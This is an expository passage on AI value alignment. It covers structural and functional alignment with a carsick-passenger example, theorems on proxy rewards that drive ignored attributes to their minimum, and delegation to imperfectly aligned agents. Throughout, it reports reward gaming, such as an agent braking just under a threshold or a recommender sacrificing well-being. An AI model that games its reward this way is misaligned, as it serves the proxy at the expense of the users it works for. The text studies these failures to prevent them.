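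Reward gaming depends more on search than on the use of numeric utilities. A learning agent tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well, so it may discover that a humanoid can earn its reward without walking properly. A planner searching for the shortest route to a goal may also choose one along the hard shoulder. An agent that follows fixed rules doesn't search for gaps in them, so it goes wrong only when it happens to meet a situation the programmer overlooked.

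## Matching the agent's utility to the user's

To avoid these errors, a designer needs a test for whether a reward matches what the user wants, and a way to build a reward that passes it. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002) offers both. It starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whose aims may differ, as when shareholders hire a manager. The usual remedy is to give the agent incentives to serve the principal's aims.

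Shapiro and Shachter add the complication that a user and a machine describe the world in different terms. A passenger cares about nausea and fear, while a car measures distances, speeds and forces. Telling the car to avoid making anyone carsick is useless if it has no sensor for carsickness.

### Structural and functional alignment

Structural alignment is the condition that the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that the agent's reward also depends on. Shapiro and Gervasio call it a conditional independence relation. Let a be the agent's action, x the features in its reward, and y the things that determine the user's utility. One way to write the condition is

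P(y | x, a) = P(y | x)

Someone who knows x would then learn nothing more about y from the agent's action. The condition doesn't restrict the size or sign of the rewards, so a car could satisfy it and still receive reward for making its passenger ill.

Functional alignment is the condition that the action the agent ranks highest is always the one the user would prefer. The designer achieves it in two steps:

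1. Give the agent features that stand in for whatever the user cares about and the agent can't sense, until structural alignment holds.
2. For each situation x that the agent can perceive, find the user's expected utility in that situation and make it the reward, so that R(x) = E[U(y) | x].

To see why this works, take the expected reward of any action a:

E[R | a] = Σ P(x | a) E[U | x] = Σ P(x | a) E[U | x, a] = E[U | a]

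The second equality relies on structural alignment, which allows E[U | x, a] to replace E[U | x]. The agent's score for each action is therefore the user's expected utility for that action, so the agent's ranking of actions matches the user's. This assumes that the user would accept the agent's probabilities for x.

### A carsick passenger

Suppose a trip is worth 10 to a passenger if it ends on time and 0 if it ends late, and carsickness subtracts 10. The car can follow the traffic ahead closely, which saves time but leads to more hard braking, or it can keep well back. Hard braking makes the passenger sick 75% of the time and gentle braking 5% of the time. All the numbers are invented.

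| | Follow closely | Keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving on time | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of braking hard | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of carsickness | 61% | 12% |
| Passenger's expected utility | 9 − 6.1 = 2.9 | 8 − 1.2 = **6.8** |

If the reward depends only on arrival time, structural alignment fails, because two trips can arrive at the same minute but differ greatly in how likely they are to make the passenger sick. Changing the size of the reward doesn't help, because the car will follow the vehicle ahead closely as long as it gets more reward for arriving on time than for arriving late.

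The car can't sense carsickness, but it does measure braking force. The designer adds this feature to the reward. Given the braking force, the chance of sickness is the same whichever way the car was driving, so structural alignment now holds. The designer then needs only four rewards:

| | Gentle braking | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 |
| Late | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 − 7.5 = −7.5 |

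Following closely now has an expected reward of 2.9 and keeping back has 6.8, exactly the passenger's own figures, so the car keeps back.

But suppose the car then learns a third skill, weaving between lanes. It never brakes hard while weaving and arrives on time on 95% of trips, but the swaying makes the passenger sick on 60% of them. The car's expected reward for weaving is 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, although the passenger's expected utility is only 9.5 − 6 = 3.5. The car will weave because its reward doesn't account for sickness caused by swaying. The designer can add a penalty for sideways force to the reward or forbid weaving. Structural alignment therefore depends on the agent's permitted skills as well as its reward, and an agent can lose it by learning a new skill even if the reward stays the same.

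### What the guarantee covers

Shapiro and Gervasio call the result the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and the designer knows this before the agent starts to learn. They argue that this should make people more willing to trust highly autonomous agents, since people can check an agent's behaviour by checking its reward.

The guarantee is limited by the agent's abilities. An aligned car with worn brakes can only use them as well as possible. If every permitted skill leads to a crash, the car will choose the skill whose outcome the passenger considers least bad.

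It also describes only the reward that the agent learns from, not how the agent learns. A car that scores its skills with linear formulas may never find the best policy for its reward, and may try bad manoeuvres before it learns to avoid them.

Aligning each agent with its own user also does not resolve conflicts between users. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* uses the example of self-driving cars that cause congestion to separate alignment problems from capability problems. The cars may plan and communicate too poorly to avoid congestion, or their objectives may be incompatible, as when two cars each aim to have the same route to themselves. Even if each car served its own passenger perfectly, their objectives would still be incompatible.

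### The cost of asking

According to Shapiro and Gervasio, designers can establish structural alignment for any user and any agent because the reward can depend on everything the agent observes and does. The agent affects the world only through its actions. If x includes those actions, knowing a adds no information beyond x.

The proof is sound, but the second step can then take too long to carry out. Suppose a car has ten sensor readings, each rounded to one of five levels, and six actions. That makes 5¹⁰ × 6, or about 59 million, combinations of readings and action, each with its own expected utility. A passenger who took ten seconds over each would need almost 19 years without a break. If carsickness also depends on how often the car has braked in the past ten minutes, x has to include some of that history, which increases the number of combinations further.

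Good stand-ins greatly reduce the work, as in the example with four rewards. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge that the assessment can become large without them, and in 2003 they were still looking for ways to make it less work. A designer could instead assume that the user's utility is a weighted sum and estimate a few weights. However, weighted sums didn't fully fit the route rankings that Rogers and Langley collected, and the guarantee no longer holds where the sum is wrong.

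The construction also assumes that the user can supply the right numbers. Someone asked to rate "braking hard" has to judge both how bad carsickness is and how often hard braking causes it. They may also count later consequences that the car will earn reward for separately, which would mix reward with value, a mistake Marklund and colleagues warn against. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that most alignment research reduces human values to preferences, often implicitly, under names such as "reward" and "utility". Asking for a number won't give a person a settled preference between two outcomes if they don't already have one.

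Numbers that were correct when the designer measured them can become wrong as the agent learns. Suppose the designer counts braking above 0.4 g as hard, and finds the 5% figure for gentle braking by studying human drivers. The car then learns to brake repeatedly at 0.39 g. Every stop counts as gentle, but the passenger is sick far more than 5% of the time. The designer couldn't see this problem in the data because human drivers seldom braked this way. Structural alignment has to hold for every policy the agent might learn, and data from one style of driving can't establish that. The designer can use a finer measurement and repeat the assessment once the car's driving has changed.

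### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

A missing feature can do much more harm than carsickness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a user who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The agent maximises a proxy utility that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest.

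Their first theorem is that if the agent settles into a final state, every ignored attribute will be at its lowest possible value. The proof is that otherwise the agent could lower an ignored attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that counts. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. Limited resources mean that the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. The starting point below is invented.

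| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together, so a designer who checked the system during this period would conclude it was working well. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true utility falls below its starting level.

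The second theorem is that the true utility can eventually fall below any level one cares to name. It relies on several assumptions:

- The user's utility and the use of resources both vary continuously and rise with every attribute.
- For any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
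- At least one ignored attribute can fall low enough.
- The agent optimises its proxy all the way.

In the table, the true utility rises and then falls, but it stops falling at 14.1 instead of dropping without limit. This is because the resource limit is on squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

The third assumption mostly determines how far the theorem applies to an agent that chooses among fixed skills. If the car's program forbids hard braking except in an emergency, it guarantees the passenger a minimum level of comfort, whatever the reward leaves out. But the first theorem still applies above that minimum, so the car will give up any amount of the remaining comfort to save a second.

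This result is compatible with the claim that alignment is always possible, even though the carsick passenger's car also has a reward that doesn't include comfort. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent can change an ignored attribute without changing the others, so no included attribute can stand in for it and structural alignment fails from the outset. In the car's case, braking force can stand in for comfort because braking is the only way the car makes anyone sick until it learns to weave.

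Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies, under somewhat stronger assumptions. If the agent can keep every ignored attribute constant, the designer can choose a proxy whose every increase also benefits the user. But the designer may not be able to list the attributes that should stay constant.

Alternatively, the user can replace the proxy from time to time. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the agent could destroy much of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe instruction is to switch off immediately. If the agent doesn't waste resources, the user can do better by giving it the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility per unit of resources. In the recommender example, an attribute of size s has sensitivity 1/(2s).

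At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two have about 0.07, so the designer's proxy is the right one. Partway through, all four have a sensitivity of 0.1, and the user should stop the agent because continuing with the same proxy would be harmful. This works only if the user notices the change before the agent has gone too far and can still intervene.

### Delegating to an imperfectly aligned agent

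Exact alignment is so demanding that users will usually have to decide whether to rely on an agent that falls short of it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) make this decision depend on the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach, meaning the acts available to it.

They first consider a user who would hand over any decision. If the agent shares the user's values, this is rational only if the user totally trusts the agent's beliefs, meaning that, for any quantity, learning that the agent expects at least t must lead the user to expect at least t too. If their values may differ, the agent must prefer one act to another whenever the user would strictly prefer it after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. This condition is close to functional alignment for every possible choice.

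Much less is necessary when the range of decisions is narrow. In one example, a user who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, at a price not yet known. The agent will report either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. The user believes the agent is underconfident, and that it always rains after the first report and never after the second. If the agent reports 60% and the bet costs 90 cents, the agent will refuse it, though a user who saw the report would accept. Yet on average, letting the agent decide is at least as good at every price as the user deciding without the report, and it is better at prices between 40 and 60 cents.

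The car that ignores braking force is misaligned with the carsick passenger, but a trip in it is still worth 2.9 to them. The passenger should let it drive if driving themselves would be worth less than that, say 2 because they are tired, but not if it would be worth 5. A trip in an aligned car would be worth 6.8, but this affects the choice only if such a car is available.

Extra reach can also make up for poor alignment. Herrmann and colleagues describe Alice, who can choose whether to open any of three boxes with uncertain payoffs. Bob has the same choice for those three boxes and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob averages 1.9. Bob could keep 1 per box as a fee, which Alice would rather not pay, and still leave her better off. Extra reach can also make things worse, as weaving did for the car.

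These averages are expected payoffs. When user and agent face different problems, Herrmann and colleagues instead add losses and missed gains, subtract the gains achieved, and treat a lower score as better. This gives gains too much weight. If a bet has an even chance of winning 10 or losing 12, accepting it gets a score of 6 − 5 = 1 and rejecting it gets 5, so the method favours a bet that loses 1 on average. Comparing expected payoffs avoids this problem without changing the main argument.

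The framework also assumes that both parties maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds, particularly for AI systems based on neural networks. They argue that if full delegation requires near-perfect alignment even when both parties meet these assumptions, it will be harder when they don't.

### Aligned enough, and for whom

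All of this work measures alignment against one user or designer at a time. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment is always relative to particular people and a matter of degree. Misalignment can arise from the system's objectives, from what people can't observe or verify about it, and from conflicts over whose interests count. Fixing one of these doesn't fix the others, and may make them worse. For example, a reward that accounts for more people's interests is harder to specify.

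LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. It learns from arrest records, but arrests depend on where police already patrol as well as on how much crime there is. In Shapiro and Shachter's terms, arrests are a bad stand-in for crime. Sending more officers to a district can raise arrests there even if crime does not rise, and the new arrests then appear to justify the patrols. The residents bear the consequences but have the least power to correct the system.

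LaCroix also argues that for sufficiently complex objectives, nobody can measure how misaligned a system is. Measuring the gap between a proxy and the true objective would require a formal statement of the true objective, and a designer who had one could use it instead. This is a good argument against a single complete score, but people can judge particular cases without a formula. A passenger can tell that a trip was unpleasant, and Knox and colleagues found serious faults in driving rewards by comparing a crash with staying parked. Such checks can reveal misalignment, though they can't prove its absence.

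The argument about whose interests count is harder to answer within Shapiro and Shachter's framework. A car whose passenger enjoys near misses, as the reckless driver does in the four-driver experiment, could be perfectly aligned with that passenger but terrify everyone else on the road. The designer could include the other drivers' utilities in the reward, but would have to decide how much weight to give each person, which can't be determined by measuring braking force. LaCroix treats such decisions as matters of governance, for regulators, auditors and public consultation. People who disagree about the weights may still accept a fair procedure for setting them, although, as LaCroix notes, a fair procedure won't correct a bad proxy or make a system easier to inspect.
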